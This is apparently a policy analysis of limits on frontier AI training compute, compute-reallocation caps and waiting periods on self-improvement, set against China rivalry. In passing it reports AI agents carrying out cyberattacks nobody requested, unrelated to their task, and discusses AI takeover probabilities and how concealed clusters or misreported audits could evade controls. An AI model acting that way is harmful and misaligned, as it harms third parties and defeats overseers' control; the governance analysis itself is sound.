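ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American legislators from Miotti's campaign group, describes the licences but includes no ban at 10^27. A developer would need a training licence above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to explain how it would manage the risks and shut the system down. Data centers and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about a hundred H100s, would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build products on a licensed model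 would need an application licence, which would also cover later modifications to the model.

ControlAI would also prohibit some capabilities in models of any size, including the ability to improve other AI systems. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, so this rule, read strictly, would restrict a gigawatt cluster more than a 10^27 ceiling would.

### Whether its holders would raise it

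A ceiling of 10^27 was above the frontier when Aguirre proposed it, but a single gigawatt site can now reach it in about a month. Under Aguirre's appendices, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe, for instance once developers could offer provable safety guarantees. The appendices don't include a finished cluster among the reasons for raising it. Similarly, the agency in the 2023 treaty draft could lift the ban only on compelling evidence that the agency itself could build such systems safely.

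On paper, at least, both authors would therefore accept the conflict. Aguirre's plan begins with the US government asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there, with no exception for those that have already bought the hardware.

Aguirre may not see the conflict as a drawback. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) argues that companies pursue AGI mainly because it could replace workers one for one, which could bring in trillions of dollars a year. Investors who expect that revenue are counting on an outcome he wants to prevent. He does expect the hardware to remain useful. According to *Compute accounting technical details*, training and running smaller models would still take huge amounts of specialised equipment, and companies would work on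 making those models better and more varied.

The footnote's reason for the number, that it is "larger than any system trained so far", is a weaker part of the plan. The reason stops being true as soon as somebody trains a larger system, and it gives governments no guidance on whether to move the ceiling then.

Better algorithms make this more urgent, because they let developers get the same capability from less compute. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. For language models, Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. At that rate, a ceiling meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by two thirds a year. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, it would drop below the compute used to train Grok 4 in about eight months.

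If the agency adjusted the limit as Aguirre suggests, his cap would start above today's frontier and fall below it in less than a year. If the agency left the limit alone for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, and the trend held, a run of 10^27 FLOP would by then match a run today with about 3.5 billion times as much compute. No such trend is likely to last 20 years, but a fixed ceiling would become very loose long before then.

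### 10^24 and the argument from ignorance

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also propose controls on runs below their 10^24 FLOP ceiling. To get approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities, and could permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

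The proposed limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training targets models that already exist. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using copies of these models, so the limit is meant to prevent large modifications. If reinforcement learning made up half of Grok 4's training compute, that stage alone used about 2,500 times the permitted amount.

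MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of numbers. The institute would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can only measure those after training a model, when it may be too late to contain it. The agreement therefore limits compute, which inspectors can check in advance.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Developers can use small experiments to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they can't reliably tell from that forecast whether the model could, for example, do AI research by itself. The forecasts also hold only if training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It admits that 10^24 is a gamble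 too, because even that much compute might be enough for superintelligence.

MIRI's other main reason for a low ceiling is algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI thinks more recent data show a much faster trend. MIRI expected one to two years to pass before an agreement took effect. By then, on the 2024 estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took three to nine times as much compute in 2025.

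Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. They would therefore also ban research that makes general models more capable or training more efficient. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without the ban, the size at which a cluster needed inspection would fall by two-thirds every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

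This is a good argument against leaving any FLOP ceiling fixed while research continues, but a weaker one for setting it at 10^24, since someone could accept every step and still choose 10^23 or 10^25.

### The models already above it

One objection to MIRI's limit is that the largest known training run used 500 times as much compute as it would allow, and neither that model nor any of the many others trained with more than 10^24 FLOP has caused a catastrophe. On this view, an agreement could permit any new model weaker than the ones people already use.

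MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not dangerous in the relevant sense, but says they may have been close. Companies had begun saying they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up AI development. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also unreliable, so the true margin could be smaller than they suggest. A future model trained with 10^24 FLOP would also be stronger than today's models trained with the same amount of compute.

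If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would be nearly six years before a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling could match Grok 4. At tenfold a year, it would be a little under three. The research ban is supposed to slow this progress, so the low ceiling is mostly a safeguard in case the ban fails.

A ceiling of 10^25 would still provide about three and a half years at the slower rate, and would give up less. MIRI's comparison with fog implies that braking has almost no downside, but MIRI says elsewhere that setting the threshold too low would forgo a huge amount of value. Its reply justifies a margin below the frontier, but how large that margin should be depends on how well one expects a research ban to work.

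The objection also points to a problem for MIRI's own plan, which would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those above the ceiling. This is safe only if those models are harmless even when run in very large numbers. Scher and colleagues say that governments would have to control inference too once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference or do much of the work of AI development. Their draft concentrates on training, and they warn that controls on inference would be more invasive.

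Each year without an agreement adds stronger models to those people could keep using under one. The models of December 2026 are considerably more capable than those MIRI was judging, so it would have to judge again. If its judgement changed, cluster owners could lose the inference business that the draft lets them keep.

### What happens to the chips

Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to check that the chips did only permitted work, such as running old models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

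Governments would also have to submit a list of chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track them.

The draft's article on chip consolidation provides no compensation. Only the commentary mentions it, suggesting that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, and would have to pay appropriate compensation. That would help an owner whose chips the government seized. But the owner of a gigawatt campus would keep the chips and the building and lose the right to train large models there, and would not be compensated for that loss under the article. The paper does acknowledge that the agreement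 would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Aguirre would rely more on controls inside the hardware. According to Keep the Future Human, the relevant chips already have the security features needed for a first version. Manufacturers could meet many of the requirements by updating the software on existing chips, although robust controls would need new designs. A regulator could then license a fixed amount of computation at a time and switch a model off by withholding the next licence. Aguirre thinks the regulator would need only usage data, with no access to the models. His four main provisions cover compute accounting, caps, liability and safety regulation, and none involves paying owners.

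ControlAI's licensing system would also leave chips in place. The regulated companies might even pay for the regulator, because ControlAI suggests funding it through fees.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining tamper-proof limits on the number of FLOP with licences that chips can check offline. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the proposal also includes inspectors, cameras and caps on chip production. Of the eight proposals they compare, only the one from Scher and colleagues would require owners to bring their chips together in monitored facilities.

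### Hiding a forbidden run

A low ceiling is harder to enforce because a developer needs far fewer chips to break it. At 40% utilisation, about 290 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, while 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 290,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of its cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, so a cluster that could break MIRI's ceiling within a year might be almost invisible from outside. They think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if the owner actively hid the site, although hiding that many would be difficult. A secret cluster at the top of that range would need more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

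MIRI accepts that larger runs are easier to notice but gave that fact little weight when choosing its thresholds. Its draft also relies on whistleblowers, intelligence services and short-notice inspections. These might work, but they would have to find perhaps a few hundred chips in a country with a reason to hide them.

The locations of the gigawatt sites are widely known, so a low ceiling would be easiest to enforce against the companies that have spent the most. A small hidden cluster might exceed it without being caught.

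### A ceiling high enough to spare every site

A third option would be to set the ceiling above anything the financed sites could do. Stargate's planned New Mexico campus could perform about 1.8×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and all the Stargate sites together about 6×10^28. The ceiling would have to be near 10^29 FLOP, or 200 times the largest known run. Even that would not allow every possible run, because the combined sites could pass it in a little over five months, or in under three months with 8-bit numbers.

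The table compares the three ceilings, assuming 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers and threefold algorithmic progress a year.

| Ceiling | Against the largest known run | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 100 days | Compute needed today to match such a run in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 500 times lower | 290 | 2.4×10^26 FLOP |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 times higher | 290,000 | 2.4×10^29 FLOP |
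| 10^29 FLOP | 200 times higher | 29 million | 2.4×10^31 FLOP |

A ceiling of 10^29 FLOP would do very little to limit the models that companies are likely to train in the next two years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI reports, training runs would reach the ceiling in late 2028, around the time the last Stargate sites are due. With two more years of algorithmic progress, a run at the ceiling would be equivalent to one using about 1,800 times Grok 4's training compute at today's efficiency. If Aguirre is right that only a quite low limit could stop dangerous AGI, a ceiling of 10^29 would not stop it. There is also no evidence that superintelligence would take more than 10^29 FLOP.

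A ceiling of 10^29 FLOP could still prevent a sudden national project in which a government pooled most of its country's chips for a single enormous run. Reaching 10^29 FLOP in 100 days would take more computing capacity than the whole world had at the end of 2025, so a violation would be hard to hide. Investors in the campuses of the 2030s would also know, before committing their money, that they could build them for inference or for many smaller models, but not for ever larger training runs.

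A ceiling above the frontier might be most useful as a first step. Inspectors could start counting chips and checking declared runs before the ceiling restricted anyone, and governments could lower it later. Scher and colleagues also propose a staged path, from transparency and confidence-building to their full agreement. But governments would have to lower the ceiling after the sites were finished, when companies would have more to lose. Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change, so either could keep the ceiling at 10^29.

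Governments have sometimes accepted limits below what they had already built. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. This precedent suggests that a ceiling need not spare every financed site. But those governments owned the ships and could choose to write them off. Most of the gigawatt clusters belong to companies, and some of the money for them comes from lenders who would not take part in the negotiations.

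## The case for limiting what clusters are used for

Governments could also limit what companies use their computing for, instead of the size of training runs. A company would have to use most of its computing to serve customers or do safety work. It could use only a small share for capability research, meaning the training, experiments and internal use of models that help make models more capable. The company could still finish its data centers and run every chip in them, so its loans would still be backed by a working business.

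This approach, compute reallocation, grew out of the 2026 debate about pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, favours a conditional version. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. They would then encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move computing and staff out of that research, for example into inference and new applications.

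### The August options

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulation. The project, a small group that forecasts AI development, calls the ideas tentative and had spent "the better part of a week" on them.

The simplest option is to pause improvements to frontier models. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. The project sees this as a stopgap.

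The second option would let research continue on a small scale. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the minimums accordingly. A company with two gigawatts, or about two million H100-equivalents, would use at least 1.4 million of them to serve customers and could use up to 100,000 for capability research. At 40% utilisation, repeating Grok 4's training run would occupy all 100,000 for nearly five months, leaving none for experiments.

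The publication rule exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Much of the work is both, and the company knows more about it than regulators do. If a company has to publish whatever it does with its safety compute, it has little reason to do capability research there, since it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, it might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making those experiments less informative about its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it advanced capabilities, and raising it once the rules work.

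Under the third option, companies could use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The project recommends choosing either this rule or the minimum shares. It expects the age rule to allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones.

The fourth option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover. In the project's illustrative example, companies going at full speed take a year and a half to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation lowers that chance to around 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. The project acknowledges that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit.

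The project thought risk limits would be the best regime if governments could run them well, because a company could gain by working more safely as well as by working more slowly. But risk limits depend on the assessors' judgement. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a November post on the project's blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Companies might then carry on as before with the assessors' approval. An auditor can at least try to measure a share of compute.

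### Counting what the chips do

Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project worked out how such a measurement might be done in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their system, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, has four steps.

First, the company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also points to the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it records which model ran and whether the output is used for training. The log also includes transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid the company to retain their data.

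Second, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It uses AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The company separately estimates how much of its computing capacity was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

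Third, it publishes a report, perhaps every two weeks, that gives the totals, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If the draws are independent, a project that used a tenth of this group's computing has a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. One that used a hundredth has a 26% chance each time and would almost certainly appear within a year.

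Fourth, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry penalties. They would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later move them into financial disclosures or make them a direct legal requirement.

They illustrate the shift with two invented reports:

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
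|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the headline change, from 66% to 20%. The 66% starting point is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies that about 70% went to research and development.

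The change in the third row matters most to a cluster's owner. A company with two million H100-equivalents would increase the number serving customers from 380,000 to about a million. It would have 2.7 times as much inference to sell, although it might have to cut prices to sell it all.

### The one-year estimate

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is their term for the period when AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The cap is somewhat stricter than the 20% cap in their illustration. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

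The figure comes from members of the AI Futures Project, who expect the explosion fairly soon. Their median dates for AI that fully automates software engineering fall between 2027 and 2030. When the project modelled its August shares, it assumed they would take effect only at that point. It counted the 5% left for capability research and added another 5% for what the published safety research would contribute to capabilities. It then compared the result with unrestricted progress, using two members' median parameters. The November cap would start earlier and allow more research, so the delay estimated for the August shares can't simply be applied to it.

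A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capability research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total capacity doubles every seven months, as the record capacity of a single site has done, 15% of its capacity will equal the old 66% after about 15 months, so capability research would run about 15 months behind where it would have been. This calculation leaves out a great deal, including AI's own contribution to research and the models the company has already trained, and its rough agreement with Dean and Larsen may be luck. But it shows why the delay depends on how fast the company builds. If capacity doubled twice as fast, capability research would be only seven or eight months behind.

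The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down by itself for about a year at most. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms.

Dean and Larsen don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, and one of the two plans they suggest is MIRI's international agreement, which has a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. In their view, reallocation could be a step towards a ceiling far below the frontier.

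### When the company doubles in size

Under a cap set as a fixed share, the compute allowed for capability research grows with what the company owns. The example is again a company with two gigawatts and a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. It uses 66% of its compute for capability research until a 15% cap takes effect, and later it builds two more gigawatts. The last column gives the largest training run it could do in 100 days if it stopped all other capability research, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

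| Situation | H100-equivalents in total | For capability research | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gigawatts, no cap | 2 million | 1.32 million | 4.6×10^27 FLOP |
| Two gigawatts, 15% cap | 2 million | 300,000 | 1.0×10^27 FLOP |
| Four gigawatts, 15% cap, same chips | 4 million | 600,000 | 2.1×10^27 FLOP |
| Four gigawatts, 15% cap, newer chips in the added half | 6.7 million | 1 million | 3.5×10^27 FLOP |

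The cap initially cuts compute for capability research by more than three quarters. If the company then doubles in size with the same chips, research compute doubles too. If the new buildings have chips as efficient as those Epoch AI expects at Stargate's New Mexico site, research compute more than triples, returning to about three quarters of its level before the cap without the company ever breaking the rule.

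To hold capability research at 300,000 H100-equivalents, the government would have to lower the share to 7.5% in the third row and 4.5% in the fourth. Algorithms would still improve while the hardware stayed constant, though probably more slowly than now, because finding better ones takes experiments, which the cap would limit.

The August proposal partly addresses this by letting the government adjust the shares as models improve. The project's longer list of options also includes a cap on the absolute amount of computing used for capability research, which would prevent a company from doing more of this research by building more clusters. But the same cap could restrict a large company without affecting a smaller rival, and negotiators would have to agree on a number, as they already struggle to do for a training-compute ceiling.

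A share limit doesn't restrict the size of a single model either. Under the 15% cap, the two-gigawatt company could still reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in a little under 100 days, or in 48 days after doubling its capacity with the same chips. The Stargate sites, with a projected 18 million H100-equivalents, could perform 9.3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days using 15% of their capacity. Even with the 5% that the August shares would leave, they could perform three times 10^27 FLOP in that time.

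A ceiling alone limits the largest model but not the overall speed of research. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP and no rule about shares, the two-gigawatt company could train a model at the limit about every two weeks. Adding the share rule would leave it enough compute for fewer than four such models a year, even if it ran no experiments. Anyone worried about both size and speed would therefore need both rules, or a share that keeps falling.

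### Amodei's speed limits

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an alarming incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

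He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models safer. His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

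In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company with a significantly more capable new model couldn't use it to improve future frontier models. The passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency increase the period substantially.

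Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, links the shorter wait to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep releasing competitive models. Amodei said the company might lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), the company moved over 100 employees to safety work, and Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial".

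A waiting period costs the owner of a cluster very little money, because it covers only the use of a new model to build its successors. The company could still sell the model to customers, keep every chip in use, and continue capability research with its previous model.

That last possibility is also why the delay would probably be modest. The previous AI model is only slightly worse, so research carries on almost as before. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.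 For a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. His estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

The two sets of results agree fairly well, but both come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. They also fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

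By the same modelling, the six-week delay in pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It also leaves out any improvement in safeguards, which Amodei gave as the reason for the delay. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the next generation of models arrives almost on schedule.

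In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo, consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while waiting periods have more lasting benefits, but they would settle for whichever is easier to get adopted.

### Whether the rules would hold

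In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and sorts the proposals into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits restrict how much progress is allowed at a time. He thinks sustainable pacing would combine the three in sequence.

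The 15% cap and a ceiling on training compute are both input limits. Amodei's waiting period, which he calls a speed limit, also looks more like an input limit in Leicht's sense, because it restricts the tools researchers may use rather than how much better the next model can be.

Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. His main worry is that companies could game them fairly easily. He would still rather have rules worked out in advance, because he expects politicians to eventually become alarmed at the speed of progress. Without a good plan, he thinks, they would resort to blunt measures such as shutting down a lab or moving all computing to external inference. The owner of a new cluster might reasonably prefer a 15% cap to a shutdown.

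Classifying research is the hardest part to get right. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capability research crisply and that there are many edge cases. They count all mixed work against the cap, which protects the limit but could restrict safety research that also makes models more useful. The August version avoided some of these problems by relying on publication, but it made companies reveal their work.

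Customer use raises a related problem, because data from it can help train the next model. The August proposal would forbid companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The November plan counts customer use that feeds into training as capability research, so a company could continue the practice but would have less compute under the cap for other capability research. Under either rule, customers' payments would still help finance the next cluster, and if the cap is a fixed share of compute, that cluster would allow more capability research.

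Dean and Larsen concede that their basic accounting could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a reported 15% could be 21%. For the two-gigawatt company, the difference is 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform about 4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is not far short of Grok 4's training run. For Stargate's projected 18 million H100-equivalents, the difference would be more than a million, enough for 3.7×10^27 FLOP in the same time. An error that hardly affects the overall pace of research could therefore hide a training run well above a 10^27 FLOP ceiling.

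The logs could still help enforce a ceiling, because they show which jobs went into which model. Dean and Larsen argue that nearly every form of pacing would benefit from this kind of record, and that seems right. Governments could require the disclosures before settling on a cap.

Someone must also be able to punish a false report. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this objection to Amodei's September essay, which compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. He doesn't think the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries didn't lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The voluntary version of Dean and Larsen's plan has the same weakness, which is presumably why they want legal liability as soon as possible.

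In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan questions whether extra compute for safety has to come from capability research. In his model, a company can take it from serving customers instead, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early and on a large scale reduces it to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on how productive extra safety research is, which nobody knows. The approach also complicates the financial argument, because it takes compute from the part of the business that earns the money.

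Finally, reallocation leaves the hardware in place, and a company could quickly move it back to capability research if the rules lapsed. If the company that has doubled to four gigawatts with the same chips raised its research share from 15% back to 66%, its research capacity would grow from 600,000 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents, twice what it had before the cap. The AI Futures Project calls such stockpiles "dry tinder" and worries more about them under an international agreement, which could last long enough for a lot of capacity to build up. Its own international plan includes a deterrent called mutually assured compute destruction. Lenders who had accepted a share limit because it kept the buildings earning revenue might object to that provision.

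## The case against any ceiling

American officials who oppose limits on AI development usually cite competition with China. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes his reply that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics. He had made the same argument in May when he called off an executive order on AI a few hours before the signing, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

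David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the White House's advisory council on science and technology, opposes having any regulator. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval while China ignored the rules. Any enforceable ceiling needs an agency, so his objection applies however high the ceiling is set. He would leave restraint to the companies, and told their leaders that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it.

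Neither man was talking about an international ceiling on training compute. Sacks objects to rules that China would not adopt, whereas a treaty would apply to both countries. Anyone who rejects a common ceiling because of rivalry with China has to show that the United States would lose even if China complied.

### What each side would give up

A limit on computing would restrict the United States where it is furthest ahead and leave China's advantages alone. The best evidence for this is in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In May 2025 the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, and China had 14%. China's production of AI chips that year was probably only 1 to 4% of the American level. But China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity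 as the United States, up from a third as much in 2000, and it trains more PhDs in science and engineering.

The table shows how much of the lead would remain under each ceiling if each country used its largest current site, Colossus 2 or Zhangbei, to train one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Ceiling | Largest American run | Largest Chinese run | American advantage |
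|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 10^29 FLOP | 5.1×10^27 | 4.5×10^26 | 11 times |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 | 4.5×10^26 | 2.2 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 10^24 | None |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not restrict anything China's largest site can do today, and the rest of the American advantage would disappear once the VNET site in Inner Mongolia expanded, which Epoch AI expects in late 2027. The rivalry argument therefore applies even to a ceiling that no known run has reached. Such a ceiling would not stop any current American project, but it would remove the United States' option of using its lead. Only a ceiling near 10^29 FLOP would largely avoid this objection, and only until American sites outgrew it.

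Phillips-Robins and his co-authors think the lead also matters for safety. In their view, authoritarian governments tend to suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl, and a close race would push democracies to cut corners. But they are writing about where data centers get built, and say they want to shift relative progress rather than speed up the overall buildout, so they shouldn't be counted as opponents of a ceiling.

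One reply is that the ability to do larger training runs is only part of the American advantage. By Carnegie's figures, the United States has about five times as much computing in advanced clusters as China, so under a 10^27 ceiling it could still run more experiments, train more models of the permitted size and serve more customers. Developers also don't seem to be making much use of the advantage in run size, since the largest known run used a tenth of the computing Colossus 2 could do in 100 days.

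Another reply is that the United States can protect its lead in other ways. Amodei wants it to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would widen the lead significantly over three to five years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

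Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, thinks the race is dangerous whoever leads it. He told American television that "mutual slowing" should be easy to agree on if Chinese developers reach the same conclusion. The Chinese response to Amodei suggests that agreement would be harder than Coxon expects.

### Why China might refuse as well

The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The Chinese government also objected, though reports differ on which ministry spoke. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) says the foreign ministry was replying to his call for chip restrictions, while *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the statement to the commerce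 ministry. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) believe that both American camps want to contain China.

These were reactions to an essay that combined a slowdown with export controls, so they don't show how China would respond to a ceiling alone. But China has a plausible reason to refuse one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the idea of governing AI by restricting computing hardware. A Chinese negotiator might well see a compute ceiling as another version of the same policy.

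A ceiling of 10^27 would let China match the United States in run size but never overtake it. The United States would keep its larger stock of chips, and export controls could preserve that lead for years. The ceiling would also limit how China could use its electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. If China solved its chip problem in the 2030s, it might be better placed than the United States to build the very largest clusters, but the treaty would bar it from using them for a single run above the ceiling.

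This objection is strongest against a ceiling that China can't yet reach, because China would accept a limit on its future training runs and get very little in return today. A ceiling of 10^24 would stop training runs in both countries, and American companies would have to stop more of them.

The two governments' fears can't both be fully justified. A common ceiling helps China catch up if the size of individual training runs matters most, but it leaves the American lead mostly intact if total computing matters more. A treaty could compensate China with access to more chips, but many American supporters of pacing want to restrict that access further. The Institute for Progress, for example, recommends talks with China on managing rapid AI progress alongside tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to gain leverage.

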